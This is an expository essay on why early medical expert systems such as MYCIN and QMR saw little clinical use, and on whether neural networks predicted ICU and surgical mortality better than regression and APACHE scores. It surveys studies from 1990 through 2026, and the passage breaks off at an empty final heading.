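Accuracy alone does not show that a system benefits patients. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 ICU patients will die under their present treatment, and a neural network identifies all 100 with no false alarms, for a perfect AUC of 1.0. The doctors had already identified 80 of them. Of the other 20, ten have a condition that can be treated further, and the treatment saves one in ten. One more patient survives, and the death rate falls from 10% to 9.9%. A trial would need more than a million patients in each group to detect so small a difference reliably.

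Most published studies evaluated only accuracy. In the blinded test of MYCIN, specialists rated its prescriptions, but no patient received a drug on its advice. Hersh wrote in a 1998 review of Marc Berg's *Rationalizing Medical Work* that the systems had had a negligible effect on care and that little data supported their use.

Shortliffe, MYCIN's main author, came to want the same kind of evidence. In his 2019 retrospective, *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, he urged companies to pay independent academic groups to test their products, as drug companies often do.

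In 1991 members of an international mailing list asked why so few researchers had studied these systems in routine use. Shortliffe answered that the problems were difficult, that the systems could disrupt doctors' work, and that without common standards it was especially hard to connect them smoothly to a hospital's other software. On his account, developers could not easily run the trials that Wyatt wanted until their programs fitted in with doctors' work and the hospital's software.

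### They did not fit the work

Randolph Miller (not the Perry Miller who built ATTENDING) worked at the University of Pittsburgh on INTERNIST-1, a program meant to cover all of internal medicine. For each disease, it stored numbers for how often each finding occurs and how strongly the finding suggests the disease. The doctor typed in the patient's findings, and the program proposed diagnoses.

In *The Demise of the "Greek Oracle" Model for Medical Diagnostic Systems*, Miller and Masarie (1990) rejected the model in which a passive doctor gives a program the facts and waits for its verdict. They believed that early developers had adopted too ambitious a model of computer diagnosis, and that this was one reason why doctors had not widely accepted the programs. They included their own earlier attitudes in the criticism.

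Van Ginneken describes the practical problems with the oracle model. Doctors had to retype information already in the patient's notes, and the sessions took too long for routine care. The program also did nothing unless a doctor chose to consult it. Doctors who feel sure of a diagnosis do not look for help, and some of them are wrong, so such a program will miss many of the patients it could help most.

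Miller's group turned INTERNIST-1 into Quick Medical Reference (QMR), which left the doctor in charge. A doctor could ask QMR which questions would confirm or rule out a disease, compare two diagnoses, have the program criticise a proposed diagnosis, or browse the disease profiles. According to *Knowledge-Based Systems in Medicine*, the redesign reflected the developers' belief that the oracle model "should be laid to rest".

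QMR still needed a source of patient data. Van Ginneken wrote in 1999 that the lack of integration into routine care was still a major impediment. Outside general practice in Britain and the Netherlands, most records were on paper. Even an electronic record might use terms that only partly matched the program's. The program also could not simply copy a doctor's entries back into the record, because doctors sometimes entered findings the patient did not have to steer its reasoning.

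*The coming of age of artificial intelligence in medicine* (Patel, Shortliffe and colleagues, 2008) records a panel discussion held in Amsterdam in 2007. Shortliffe told the panel that the idea of stand-alone consultation had been "well debunked" by the late 1980s. Vimla Patel, who studies how doctors reason, said that most failures of health information technology came from neglect of the people who had to use it rather than from flawed technology. Heather Heathfield, who had worked on a "cooperative" program for diagnosing breast disease, also blamed a poor fit between the systems and doctors' work in her 1999 article *The Rise and "Fall" of Expert Systems in Medicine*.

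Developers had paid some attention to their users. *Anticipating the Second Decade*, the closing chapter of a collection on the field's first ten years, lists design requirements based on what physicians said they would demand of a program before using it routinely. In 1991 Shortliffe maintained that the best work had always been done with such needs in mind.

Marc Berg, a Dutch physician and sociologist, thought the difficulty went deeper than design. He studied three kinds of tool: the Leeds program for acute abdominal pain, Wyatt's ACORN, and a treatment protocol for breast cancer. Taylor's 1998 review of Berg's book, *Rationalizing Medical Work*, retells the case of a patient who developed a fever after a bone marrow transplant. As the staff's idea of the illness changed, they described his temperature as a single peak, then as stabilising, then as still rising, then as not responding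 to treatment. One of four tubes of his blood showed signs of infection. The cancer specialist saw this as a reason to change the treatment, but the bacteriologist later said that one tube in four was nothing.

A rule such as "if the fever persists and the blood shows infection, change the antibiotic" would not have settled the matter, because the doctors disagreed about whether the fever was persisting and whether one tube counted as evidence of infection. *Reading :: Rationalizing Medical Work* (Spinuzzi, 2005) quotes a doctor who complained to Berg that nobody agreed on what the result of a particular test should be. The doctor said it could be a figure, or "The angle the leg makes with the table?"

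To get a tool working, its builders have to settle such questions in advance. Berg found that they did so by tailoring the tool to one hospital, cutting down the tasks it handled, and retreating from their original reasons for building it. A tool tailored to one hospital is hard to move to another. Shortliffe also noted that the systems were hard to move, and blamed differences in local culture and procedure, a lack of standard terms, and prejudice against anything invented elsewhere.

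Hospitals also adapted to the tools. Staff filled in standard forms and focused on data they could collect reliably. They left out details such as a patient's home life, which a doctor might consider when deciding on admission. The builders of the breast cancer protocol chose predictable measurements, which then helped define which patients counted as potentially curable.

Miller and Masarie hoped that a better design would suit the way doctors already worked. Berg thought that any formal tool would change the work, for better and worse, and that a hospital should consider the consequences of adopting one. He did not regard the research as a failure. In *On Distribution, Drift and the Electronic Medical Record*, he wanted to explain the power of such tools without attributing "mythical capacities" to them or to human work.

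### Nobody could see inside them or say who answered for their errors

Many developers turned to neural networks in the 1990s because maintaining rules was laborious. Van Ginneken reports that several networks performed about as well as experts, but that this success did not extend to areas where doctors needed an explanation. She cites a 1990 study by Hart and Wyatt of neural networks as "black boxes".

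A program that gives no reasons is hard to use when the doctor disagrees with it. Suppose a program puts a patient's risk of death at 70% and the doctor thinks it is nearer 20%. If the program gives its reasons, the doctor may notice that it does not account for a drug that is lowering the patient's blood pressure, or may realise that she has overlooked a kidney result. Without reasons, she can only accept the number or ignore it. Van Ginneken thought that a black box of this kind unjustly discarded the doctor's expertise, and noted that doctors might feel it was taking away their skills.

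Shortliffe agreed, but only for some kinds of software. In 2018, he and a colleague wrote that black boxes are unacceptable in a tool that advises clinicians directly on diagnosis or treatment. In his experience, clinicians asked for explanations less often as they got used to a program, but still wanted to be able to ask. He thought explanation mattered less for software that reads signals or images, because a doctor can check the same image.

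Expert systems could show their rules, but users could not easily see which diseases they covered. If INTERNIST-1 left a disease off its list, the doctor could not immediately tell whether the program had rejected the disease or did not cover it. The developers had tested the program only on diseases it covered. This was a fair way to test the program, but van Ginneken objected that it was unfair to users. She also pointed out the paradox that doctors who can tell that a program covers their patient's problem have already worked out what kind of problem it is, and so have less need of the program. Books also have limited coverage, but readers can see what is in them.

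The question of blame arose before neural networks. Schwartz predicted legal problems in 1970, and MYCIN's evaluators left its legal position open. Hanson and Marshall point out that legal and financial rules require a responsible person to write and sign entries in the patient's chart. A doctor who signs for a decision based on a program's advice takes responsibility for reasoning that somebody else wrote down or that a network learned from data. Berg noticed that hospital staff consistently described events afterwards as the decisions of individual physicians, leaving out the tools and routines that had shaped them.

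Van Ginneken proposed that developers be responsible for the software and professional medical organisations for the medical knowledge in it. Research groups rarely had the resources to keep that knowledge up to date, since an average disease profile in QMR drew on more than 70 publications.

### They did not fail

Miller (1994), in *Medical Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, complained that articles often began by saying that, after years of research and millions of dollars, no diagnostic system was in widespread use. He wrote that this was true of any single system but misleading about the field, because diagnostic systems, "many simple and some complex", were by then everywhere.

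The best example is automated interpretation of the electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. In *Artificial Intelligence Methods and Systems for Medical Consultation*, a chapter in a 1984 collection, Kulikowski described it as routinely available and called it a notable success in a field where remarkably few systems had got beyond the prototype stage. By 2019, according to Shortliffe, computers wrote ECG reports in much of the world, and a cardiologist checked and approved them. Doctors who ordered the test could still look at the tracing and disagree. Shortliffe thought the computer was generally as accurate as a person and sometimes more so, because it does not get tired or distracted.

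An ECG machine avoids several of the problems that held back MYCIN. It records the signal itself, so nobody has to type anything in, and its report arrives with a test that the doctor has already ordered.

Other methods entered hospital software gradually. Laboratory results and vital signs were among the first patient data that hospitals stored in structured electronic form, and developers used them in programs that warned doctors of dangerous values. Van Ginneken describes this as a shift in decision support towards what hospital computers allowed. Developers later wrote programs that commented on a doctor's plan or checked it against a protocol.

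Shortliffe also thought that the label "artificial intelligence" had disappeared faster than the work. Newspapers in the 1980s had predicted that expert systems would transform society, and medicine often featured in these stories. When the predictions failed, funders cut support for anything called AI, a slump that researchers call an "AI winter". Scientists renamed their work. People who worked on representing knowledge built "ontologies", organised vocabularies of the concepts in a field, and people who worked on machine learning met at conferences on "knowledge discovery in databases". Shortliffe told the 2007 panel that the field was robust, though less visible than in its heyday. Another panellist, Mario Stefanelli, quoted the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who called the idea that AI had failed a "stupid myth".

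In *The adolescence of AI in medicine* (1993), Shortliffe argued that judging the research fairly required a suitable definition of success and had to take into account the researchers' aims and the complexity of the problems. Scientists who set out to understand medical reasoning, or to find new methods for computer science, could succeed without changing patient care on the wards.

### Which of these can be true together

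Several of the explanations reinforce each other. A program that doctors rarely open cannot improve care enough for a trial to detect the benefit, so poor fit with hospital work could explain the lack of evidence. A hospital also has little reason to rearrange its work around a program that nobody has shown to be useful. Doctors' fear of blame adds to both problems, because a doctor who followed an unproven program over a colleague's opinion would find the decision hard to defend.

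Hanson and Marshall's point about experts is harder to reconcile with Miller and Masarie's point about design. Sending advice to the bedside automatically should help when useful advice reaches doctors too late or takes too much typing, but it will not help patients if the program only tells doctors what they or a colleague already know.

The black-box objection is a better explanation for neural networks than for expert systems. MYCIN could print the rule behind a conclusion on request, and it still never entered routine care, so opacity cannot be the only reason systems were not adopted. The success of computer ECG interpretation also suggests that doctors will accept a conclusion without an explanation if they can check it themselves.

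Coiera and Shortliffe disagreed less about the facts than their conclusions suggest. In a 1991 discussion on the mailing list about what the field had contributed, Shortliffe wrote that it had clearly contributed to artificial intelligence and psychology but had not yet had an impact on clinical medicine. But Coiera judged the research by whether it had changed medical practice, while Shortliffe also counted methods that had spread under other names.

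Automated ECG interpretation shows that doctors accepted one kind of automated advice, but it is weaker evidence that they accepted what the builders of expert systems had invented. Kulikowski listed it as a success of "automated decision making", a broader category than expert systems. Shortliffe's 2019 retrospective cites it as a precedent for software that reads medical images, and does not trace it back to MYCIN.

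### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement is about facts that researchers could check, such as accuracy. If neural networks predicted deaths clearly better than APACHE II in fair comparisons on new patients, the claim that they added nothing to the simple scores would be wrong. If they only matched APACHE II, clinicians would have had little reason to collect the extra data and accept a less transparent method.

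Another explanation is that the systems may not have improved care. This differs from the lack of evidence that Wyatt and Altman complained about, because a treatment can work without evidence that it does. Trials in which only some doctors receive computer advice can show whether the advice changes what doctors do and whether patients do better as a result.

If Miller and Masarie were right, systems that took their data directly from monitors or laboratory computers should have done better than programs that needed a doctor to type it in. If advice arrived automatically and still changed nothing, that would count against their explanation and in favour of Hanson and Marshall's.

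Researchers testing the black-box objection need to separate doctors' distrust of unexplained predictions from doubt about whether those predictions are right. The objection would be stronger if doctors ignored accurate predictions that they could not inspect but followed equally accurate ones that came with reasons. Its supporters would also have to show that explanations help doctors catch a program's mistakes.

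Some obstacles were also specific to the period. Van Ginneken blamed paper records, incompatible vocabularies and free-text notes that computers could not read. Hanson and Marshall thought the supply of experts and the quality of the software might change. If such conditions were the main cause, adoption should have risen as hospitals installed electronic records and software improved. Berg's argument gives less reason to expect this, because staff using an electronic record still have to decide whether a fever is persisting and whether one tube in four counts as an infection.

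## Did neural networks predict death better than the scores?

In 1993, researchers began comparing neural networks with other ways of predicting death in intensive care. The published results are mixed and depend heavily on the method used for comparison. Some teams used APACHE II with the weights Knaus's team had derived from American patients. Others fitted a new logistic regression to the same patients and measurements that the network learned from. Only a newly fitted regression shows whether the network's flexibility adds anything, since any model fitted to local patients can beat a formula that has become less accurate.

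### Small studies with large gains

*Prediction of outcome in critically ill patients using artificial neural-network* (Dybowski, 1996), published in the Lancet, reported one of the strongest early results for neural networks. Dybowski's team selected 258 patients with shock and a body-wide inflammatory reaction from a database of 4,484 ICU patients at a London teaching hospital. They trained the network on 168 of them and tested it on the other 90. They tuned it with a genetic algorithm, which starts with a set of candidate designs and repeatedly keeps the better ones, combines them and varies them. After seven rounds, the best network had an AUC of 0.863 for death in hospital, compared with 0.753 for a logistic regression. The team credited the network's ability to pick up interactions between measurements.

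Ninety patients is a small test, and a standard formula shows how far chance could have moved the two AUCs. If *A* is the AUC, *d* the number of patients who died and *s* the number who survived, the standard error is the square root of

$$\frac{A(1-A) + (d-1)(Q_1 - A^2) + (s-1)(Q_2 - A^2)}{d \times s}$$

where *Q*₁ = *A*/(2 − *A*) approximates the chance that two patients who died both rank above the same survivor, and *Q*₂ = 2*A*²/(1 + *A*) the chance that one patient who died ranks above two survivors. Suppose that half of the 90 died, a plausible share for patients in shock. The standard error is then 0.039 for the network and 0.051 for the regression.

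The two models' AUCs differed by 0.110. The standard error of that difference depends on how strongly the AUCs are correlated, because both models were tested on the same 90 patients. If a few of those patients were unusually hard to predict, both AUCs would have been lower.

| Correlation between the two AUCs | Standard error of the gap | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.065 | 1.7 |
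| 0.3 | 0.055 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.047 | 2.4 |
| 0.7 | 0.037 | 3.0 |

The network's lead is statistically significant by the usual convention (more than 1.96 standard errors) if the two models' correlation is at least about 0.26, or about 0.43 if only 30 of the 90 patients died. Models that share patients and measurements normally agree at least that well, so the lead was probably not pure luck. Its size is much less certain, because with a correlation of 0.5 the data fit any true gain between about 0.02 and 0.20.

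The calculation also assumes that researchers did not use the test patients to choose the network. If they compared many designs on the final test group and kept the best, that design will have won partly because it happened to suit those patients, and its AUC will be too high.

*Comparison between logistic regression and neural networks to predict death in patients* (Jaimes, Farbiarz and colleagues, 2005) found an even larger gap. The study followed 533 people who came to two emergency rooms in Medellín, Colombia, with a suspected infection, 101 of whom died within 28 days. The network's AUC was 0.878 and the regression's was 0.752.

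The regression had several handicaps, however. The team left out age because older patients also tended to have more chronic disease. They dropped three other measurements that were not statistically significant, then rounded the weights to whole numbers to give doctors a simple score from 0 to 12. The network kept all ten measurements and had 368 hidden units. Some of the gap therefore comes from turning the regression into a score that a doctor can add up at the bedside. Jaimes and colleagues doubted that the difference mattered much clinically, and they wanted both models tested on a new group of patients.

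The most striking result came from 81 patients with bleeding in the brain. The researchers had already published a regression model that correctly classified 79% of those who died and 90% of those who survived. In *Artificial neural networks improve the prediction of mortality in intracerebral hemorrhage* (1999), they trained a network on the same data, and it classified all 81 patients correctly, compared with 85% for regression. A second network, built as a check, was equally accurate. But an overfitted network would also produce a perfect score on so few patients, and the researchers wrote that only a well-validated network might have a role in patient care.

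Buchman, Kubos and colleagues (1994) used a tougher test, but to predict long stays rather than deaths. In *A comparison of statistical and connectionist models for the prediction of chronicity*, they developed models on past surgical ICU patients and tested them on later ones, 491 patients in all, to predict who would stay longer than seven days. Three networks with different designs all predicted long stays more reliably than logistic regression did, but the networks' predictions got worse over time. Length of stay depends on hospital habits as well as illness, so a model of it can go out of date quickly. A test on patients from the same months would have missed the decline.

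### A local network against an imported formula

The largest of the early successes came from a public hospital in Mumbai. Nimgaonkar and coworkers collected the APACHE II measurements for 2,962 admissions to one ICU, according to Jaimes and colleagues' summary of their 2004 study. They trained a network on 1,962 of these patients and tested it on the other 1,000. In the test group, 337 patients died, compared with 336 deaths predicted by the network and 246 by APACHE II. The AUC was 0.87 for the network and 0.77 for APACHE II.

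The team also checked calibration with the Hosmer-Lemeshow statistic, which sums the mismatches between predicted and actual deaths across ten groups of patients sorted by predicted risk. A perfect model scores 0, and in this test a score above about 18 meant a worse fit than chance would explain. APACHE II scored 123.5 and the network 22.4, so the network was far closer but still failed the test.

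A network of this size could easily have overfitted. It had 22 inputs and two hidden layers of 15 units each:

| Connections | Weights | Constants | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs to first hidden layer | 22 × 15 = 330 | 15 | 345 |
| First to second hidden layer | 15 × 15 = 225 | 15 | 240 |
| Second hidden layer to output | 15 | 1 | 16 |
| **Whole network** | | | **601** |

The Mumbai network had 601 weights, while a logistic regression on the same 22 inputs has 23 numbers to estimate. About a third of the patients died, so the 1,962 training cases included roughly 660 deaths. The team kept 30% of those cases aside to decide when to stop training, which left about 460 deaths to set the weights, less than one per weight. Jaimes and colleagues cite a rule of thumb for regression that calls for at least ten deaths per risk factor.

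Even so, the network's AUC fell only from 0.887 on the training patients to 0.87 on the test patients, probably because training was stopped early. A network behaves much like a logistic regression while its weights are still near their small starting values, and it becomes more complicated as training continues. A network stopped early is therefore less flexible than its number of weights suggests.

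The Mumbai network may have outperformed APACHE II because it had learned from patients in the same ward, while APACHE II used weights from American hospitals of around 1980. Overfitting does not explain the result. The Mumbai doctors pointed out that their patients had different illnesses and their hospital had fewer staff and less equipment. They did not fit a new logistic regression to the 1,962 training patients, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from local data and how much from the network.

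A comparison from Britain and Ireland suggests that local data mattered a good deal. In 1999, Wong and Young compared a network with APACHE II on records of 8,796 patients from 26 ICUs. The two were about equally good at separating patients who died from survivors, and fitted about equally well. The Mumbai team thought that British patients might be more like the American patients on whom APACHE II was developed, which would leave less room for a network to improve on the score.

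The network did have one practical advantage in Mumbai. When the team cut its inputs from 22 to 15, the AUC was 0.88. Most of the removed inputs concerned chronic illness. Fewer inputs mean less data to collect, although a statistician can also remove inputs from a regression.

### Networks against a regression on the same patients

Gilles Clermont, an intensive care doctor at the University of Pittsburgh, and his colleagues ran a better-controlled test in 2001. They took 1,647 admissions to seven ICUs and gave a neural network and a logistic regression the same information: age and the physiological measurements from APACHE III, a successor to APACHE II. They trained both on 1,200 patients and tested them on the other 447. All the models had AUCs between 0.80 and 0.84.

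They then retrained the models on 800, 400 and 200 patients and tested them on the same 447. With 800 training patients, the network's predicted risks fitted slightly better than the regression's. With 400 or 200, both fitted badly. An earlier study, *Modeling mortality in the intensive care unit* (Doig, Inman and colleagues, 1993), had also found the two methods about equal. It used 15 measurements taken on the third day from 422 patients who had stayed more than 72 hours.

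Studies of coronary bypass surgery could include many more patients, because surgeons perform the operation often and some regions keep a register of every case. Tu, Weinstein and McNeil (1998), in *Predicting mortality after coronary artery bypass surgery*, trained their models on 4,782 patients who had the operation in Ontario in 1991 and tested them on 5,309 patients from 1992 and 5,517 from 1993.

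Tu and colleagues also asked what the network was learning. They trained one network to the end and compared it with a "saturated" regression, which included every possible interaction between risk factors. The two gave similar predictions, and both did badly on the later patients. A second network, stopped early in training, and a plain regression with no interactions both held up well. In 1993 their AUCs were 0.78 and 0.77, a difference well within chance. Their predictions were also similar, with a correlation of 0.95.

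The Ontario result also shows that overfitting is not peculiar to networks. A regression overfits too if a statistician gives it enough terms.

Richard Lippmann, an engineer, and David Shahian, a heart surgeon, published two comparisons on bypass patients. *Predicting the Risk of Complications in Coronary Artery Bypass Operations* (Lippmann, Kukolich and Shahian, 1994) found networks slightly better than regression at predicting death, stroke and kidney failure in 1,257 patients from one clinic. *Coronary Artery Bypass Risk Prediction Using Neural Networks* (Lippmann and Shahian, 1997) used a national database of 80,606 patients, about half for training and the rest for testing. Every method, including networks with no, one or two hidden layers, had an AUC of about 0.76.

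In the large study, Lippmann and Shahian did find one use for a network. Averaging its predictions with those of the regression gave slightly better calibration than either the best network or the regression alone, and corrected the errors both models made in judging the risk of the sickest patients.

The most thorough of these tests was *A Comparison of Statistical Learning Methods on the GUSTO Database* (Ennis, Hinton and colleagues, 1998), which used records from GUSTO-I, a trial of clot-dissolving drugs for heart attacks that enrolled 41,021 patients in 15 countries. The team had ample expertise in both methods, since it included Geoffrey Hinton, who helped popularize back-propagation in the 1980s, and Robert Tibshirani, a leading statistician. They trained their models on 27,220 patients and tested them on 13,610. Of all the patients, 7% had died within 30 days.

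The networks were compared with a carefully built regression that another group had already published. It allowed curved relationships for pulse and height and included one interaction, between age and Killip class, a grading of heart failure. Its AUC was 0.820. A version without the curves and the interaction reached 0.818, and three kinds of network reached 0.815 to 0.817. A single decision tree, which sorts patients by a series of yes-or-no questions, had the lowest AUC, at 0.752.

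Ennis and colleagues were surprised that so much data did not help the flexible methods, and they looked for reasons. The other group had chosen its regression terms using all the patients, including those in the test, which may have improved its results slightly. Doctors had also already combined several measurements into the Killip class, which left less for a network to find. Age and Killip class alone gave an AUC of 0.787.

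Ennis and colleagues also suspected that death after a heart attack is hard to predict. Two patients with identical measurements can have different outcomes, because much of what decides the outcome is not in the record. Flexible methods need a clear pattern to find. Engineering data often have a strong pattern and little noise, but the researchers thought that medical data usually had a weak pattern and a lot of noise.

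New kinds of data could help more than a new method. In *Mortality assessment in intensive care units via adverse events*, Silva, Cortez and colleagues studied 13,164 patients from 42 European ICUs. They measured how often and for how long four bedside readings went out of range: blood pressure, heart rate, oxygen level and urine output. SAPS II, a European score based on first-day measurements, had an AUC of 0.80. Regressions that used the out-of-range measures reached 0.826 to 0.852, and networks with the same inputs reached 0.839 to 0.871. The networks added between 0.013 and 0.02 over the regressions, and most of the remaining gain over SAPS II came from the readings. These covered the patient's whole stay, which gave them an advantage over a first-day score.

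### Why the results differed

A model's test result could depend on how patients are randomly split into training and test groups. Eftekhar, Mohammad and colleagues (2005) measured this variation in *Comparison of artificial neural network and logistic regression models*, using data on 1,271 patients with head injuries from six hospitals in Tehran, 7.5% of whom died. They split the patients 1,000 times into 839 for training and 432 for testing, and trained a new neural network and a new logistic regression model each time.

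The network had the higher AUC in 77.8% of the splits, with an average of 0.965 compared with 0.954. A team that had made only one split would have had a 22% chance of reaching the opposite conclusion. The network was better calibrated in 56.4% of splits. Eftekhar and colleagues also counted how many patients each model classified correctly, treating any risk above 50% as a prediction of death, and the regression did better in 68% of splits. Each test group included only about 32 deaths, so a few patients could change which model did better.

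The comparisons show a pattern when sorted by number of training patients. Each tests a neural network against a regression fitted to the same patients, but the outcomes and types of patient differ between comparisons.

| Study | Training patients | Network AUC | Regression AUC | Network's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dybowski | 168 | 0.863 | 0.753 | 0.110 |
| Jaimes and colleagues | about 400 | 0.878 | 0.752 | 0.126 |
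| Eftekhar and colleagues | 839 | 0.965 | 0.954 | 0.011 |
| Clermont and colleagues | 1,200 | 0.80 to 0.84 | 0.80 to 0.84 | about 0 |
| Tu and colleagues | 4,782 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.01 |
| Silva and colleagues | about 8,700 | 0.839 to 0.871 | 0.826 to 0.852 | 0.013 to 0.020 |
| Ennis and colleagues | 27,220 | 0.815 to 0.817 | 0.820 | −0.005 to −0.003 |
| Lippmann and Shahian | 40,480 | 0.76 | 0.76 | about 0 |

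The two large gains come from the two smallest training groups. If the networks' flexibility explained these gains, we would expect them in the larger groups, because a flexible model needs more data than a simple one.

*Comparison of artificial neural networks with other statistical approaches* (Sargent, 2001) found the same pattern in a wider search, which collected 28 comparisons that each used more than 200 patients. Networks did better than regression in ten, worse in four, and similarly in 14. Of the eight studies with more than 5,000 patients, seven were ties and one favoured regression. In the 20 smaller studies, networks did better ten times and worse three times.

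Chance would produce large differences in both directions in small studies, so a surplus of small studies that favour networks suggests that researchers were more likely to write up successes, or journals to print them. Sargent saw some signs of this publication bias. He concluded that networks should not replace standard statistical methods, but that researchers should keep using both.

Overfitting would also make networks look more accurate than they are in any small study without a separate test group. Ennis and colleagues had a rough way to estimate how large a network can be for a given number of patients. If half the patients die, each outcome provides at most one bit of information, and each weight needs about three bits. By this estimate, the 81 patients with brain haemorrhage were enough for at most 27 weights. The researchers had 14 facts about each patient, and a network with 14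 inputs and only two hidden units already has 33 weights.

In 2000, Schwarzer, Vach and Schumacher, statisticians working in Germany and Denmark, published an article listing common mistakes in the use of neural networks in cancer research. Their summary of the project, *Artificial neural networks in oncology*, describes simulations in which uncritical use of a network produced implausible risk curves. Such a curve might show a patient's risk rising, falling and rising again as one measurement increases, for no medical reason. Advocates saw flexibility as the great advantage of networks, but Schwarzer and colleagues thought one could equally see it as a major concern. They found no evidence that networks had yet brought real progress in diagnosing cancer or predicting its course.

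The results of StatLog, a large European project, were used to argue both for and against neural networks. StatLog compared five neural methods with 19 statistical and decision-tree methods on 22 datasets, three of them medical. By Wyatt's count, a neural method was the most accurate on only one dataset, which concerned DNA, and traditional statistical methods were the most accurate on all three medical datasets. The leaders of StatLog wrote that networks, used with care, were the best or nearly the best in nearly all cases. Both statements can be true, since a method can often come a close second but rarely first.

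By then, Dybowski had become more cautious. In Dybowski (2000), *Neural computation in medicine*, he quoted both readings of StatLog and wrote that a correctly trained network is not necessarily the most accurate choice. He advised anyone who wants to use one to compare its performance and ease of use with those of standard statistical methods. He also described Goodman and Harrell's rule that if the difference between the network and the linear model is not statistically significant, the linear model should be chosen because it is simpler to compute and interpret. Under this rule, the regression would have been chosen for bypass surgery in Ontario.

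Clermont gave more specific advice in a 2005 commentary on the Colombian study. He noted that Jaimes and colleagues had not tested their network on new patients and might have overstated their conclusion. Where logistic regression is an option, he would use a network only if standard models perform poorly, the researcher suspects strong interactions between risk factors but doesn't know what they are, and there is little need to know how much each factor contributes. He would also want the researcher to be able to validate the network properly and to have expert help building it.

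Predicting death in the ICU met few of these conditions in the 1990s. Regression already performed fairly well, and doctors wanted to know which measurements accounted for a patient's risk. Clermont also argued that a researcher who could foresee the important interactions could add them to a regression instead of building a network. He added that networks work much better when the researcher already knows about U-shaped relationships, such as the danger of both high and low white cell counts, and prepares the data accordingly, as Knaus's team did for APACHE II.

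### National registries and later methods

Small samples are less of a problem in more recent work, because several countries now have registries that cover every ICU. Holmgren, Andersson and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial neural networks improve and simplify intensive care mortality prognostication*, used 217,289 first admissions in Sweden between 2009 and 2017. They tried 200 network designs, chose the best without using the test group, and then tested it on that group of 36,214 patients. The network's AUC for death within 30 days was 0.889, compared with 0.850 on the same patients for SAPS 3, a score computed from the first hour's measurements. With this many patients, the standard error of each AUC is only about 0.002, so chance cannot explain the gap.

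Holmgren and colleagues compared their network with SAPS 3, which the Swedish registry had recalibrated in 2016. Recalibration normally changes how points convert into a risk, not the points themselves. SAPS 3 predicted too few deaths among old patients and too many among young ones, and Holmgren and colleagues thought that the network's better handling of age might account for most of its gain. They did not fit a regression with a curved term for age, which might have done the same, so their conclusion that logistic regression "should be abandoned" goes further than their comparison supports. Their finding that a network with eight inputs matched SAPS 3, which needs more than 20, is more useful to a hospital.

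Networks trained on other registries could use information that the old scores did not include. According to the engineering news site GlobalSpec, Danish researchers trained a network on the first-day physiology and earlier disease history of more than 230,000 ICU patients.

A study from Hong Kong, *Prediction of hospital mortality among critically ill patients in a single centre* (Lau, Shum and colleagues, 2024), compared a neural network with an old and a newer version of the APACHE score. It covered 14,503 patients admitted to one ICU over ten years, with 1,400 held back for the final test. The network used the same measurements as APACHE IV.

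| Model | AUC, development patients | AUC, held-back patients |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| APACHE IV | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| APACHE II | 0.80 | 0.85 |

On the held-back patients, the network was clearly better than APACHE II, but its lead over APACHE IV could have been due to chance. Neither APACHE formula had been fitted to either group, yet both did better on the held-back patients than on the development patients, so the held-back patients may have been easier to predict. The network did slightly worse on them, which suggests that its figure for the development patients was too high.

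The network's predicted risks matched the death rates better than APACHE IV's did. APACHE IV is based on American admissions from 2002 and 2003, and it predicts too many deaths in Hong Kong. Between 2008 and 2018, the ratio of actual to predicted deaths there fell from 0.81 to 0.65. A network trained on recent local patients does not have that problem yet, but it will develop it as care changes unless somebody retrains it. Lau and colleagues recommended testing their network at other hospitals.

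The largest review of the wider question, *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning* (2019), covers 71 studies that compared logistic regression with machine learning, which includes neural networks and other methods that learn patterns from data. The median study had 1,250 patients, and 26 of the 71 used a neural network. The reviewers found 282 comparisons and sorted them by risk of bias, meaning the risk that a flaw in the design had favoured one method.

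Machine learning had no advantage on average in the 145 comparisons at low risk of bias, but it had a clear one in the 137 at high risk. The reviewers measured the difference on a logarithmic scale, so its size in AUC depends on the starting point. If regression has an AUC of 0.75, the average advantage in the high-risk comparisons is equivalent to an AUC of about 0.81 for machine learning. The low-risk comparisons are consistent with an average anywhere from 0.71 to 0.78, so they don't rule out a small benefit. The reviewers also reported that 56 of the 71 studies did not address calibration.

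Reviews from 2026 seem to disagree about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Progress in sepsis prediction models* reports that machine learning predicts deaths better than traditional scores. One model it cites, built on American records, had an AUC of 0.873 on American patients and 0.844 in Chinese teaching hospitals. *Machine learning for predicting mortality in patients with sepsis*, which pools results from dozens of models, finds that random forests and XGBoost, two popular methods that combine many decision trees, have no substantial advantage over logistic regression. Regression had an average AUC of 0.81 on validation patients, and the tree methods were between 0.81 and 0.83.

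The two reviews compare machine learning with different things, so both can be right. A new model, including a new regression, will often beat an old score. However, the pooled analysis provides little evidence about neural networks. The highest AUC on validation patients, 0.94, came from a deep learning model (a neural network with many layers) that only one study had tested.

Data preparation can also raise the figures. ICU records contain many more survivors than deaths, and some teams balance the two groups before training. *HQML-ICU*, a 2026 paper on predicting ICU deaths, criticises a study whose model reached 0.918 after its researchers discarded survivors until the groups were equal. Another study reached 0.94 on data balanced with artificial patients, which a program creates by blending the records of real ones. If researchers do this before setting test patients aside, blends of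 the test patients can end up in the training data. Balancing also makes the predicted risks too high for an ordinary ward, where most patients survive.

Some recent studies are also small. *Comparison between traditional logistic regression and machine learning for predicting mortality* (Wu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) used 606 sepsis patients from a single hospital in Guangzhou, far fewer than the Mumbai team had two decades earlier. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Mortality in Intensive Care Unit Patients* studied 1,919 ICU patients with a build-up of lactic acid and reported an AUC of 0.81 for regression and 0.79 for a neural network. With 384 test patients, that difference does not convincingly show that either method is better.

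The newest networks for this kind of data, called tabular foundation models, learn from many other tables before they see the hospital's own records. Their results in intensive care so far are mixed. *Tabular Foundation Models for Clinical Survival Analysis via Survival-Aware Adaptation* (2026) applies them to predicting when patients will die, using two large collections of American ICU records, MIMIC-IV and eICU. After some further training, they matched or beat the statistical, tree-based and older neural models. But tree-based methods are now harder for neural networks to beat than APACHE II was, and in *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) one of them, XGBoost, outscored a leading foundation model, TabPFNv2, by 0.819 to 0.773 on a MIMIC task and by 0.792 to 0.741 on an eICU task. Using only half of TabPFNv2's layers made almost no difference on either task.

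### What would settle it

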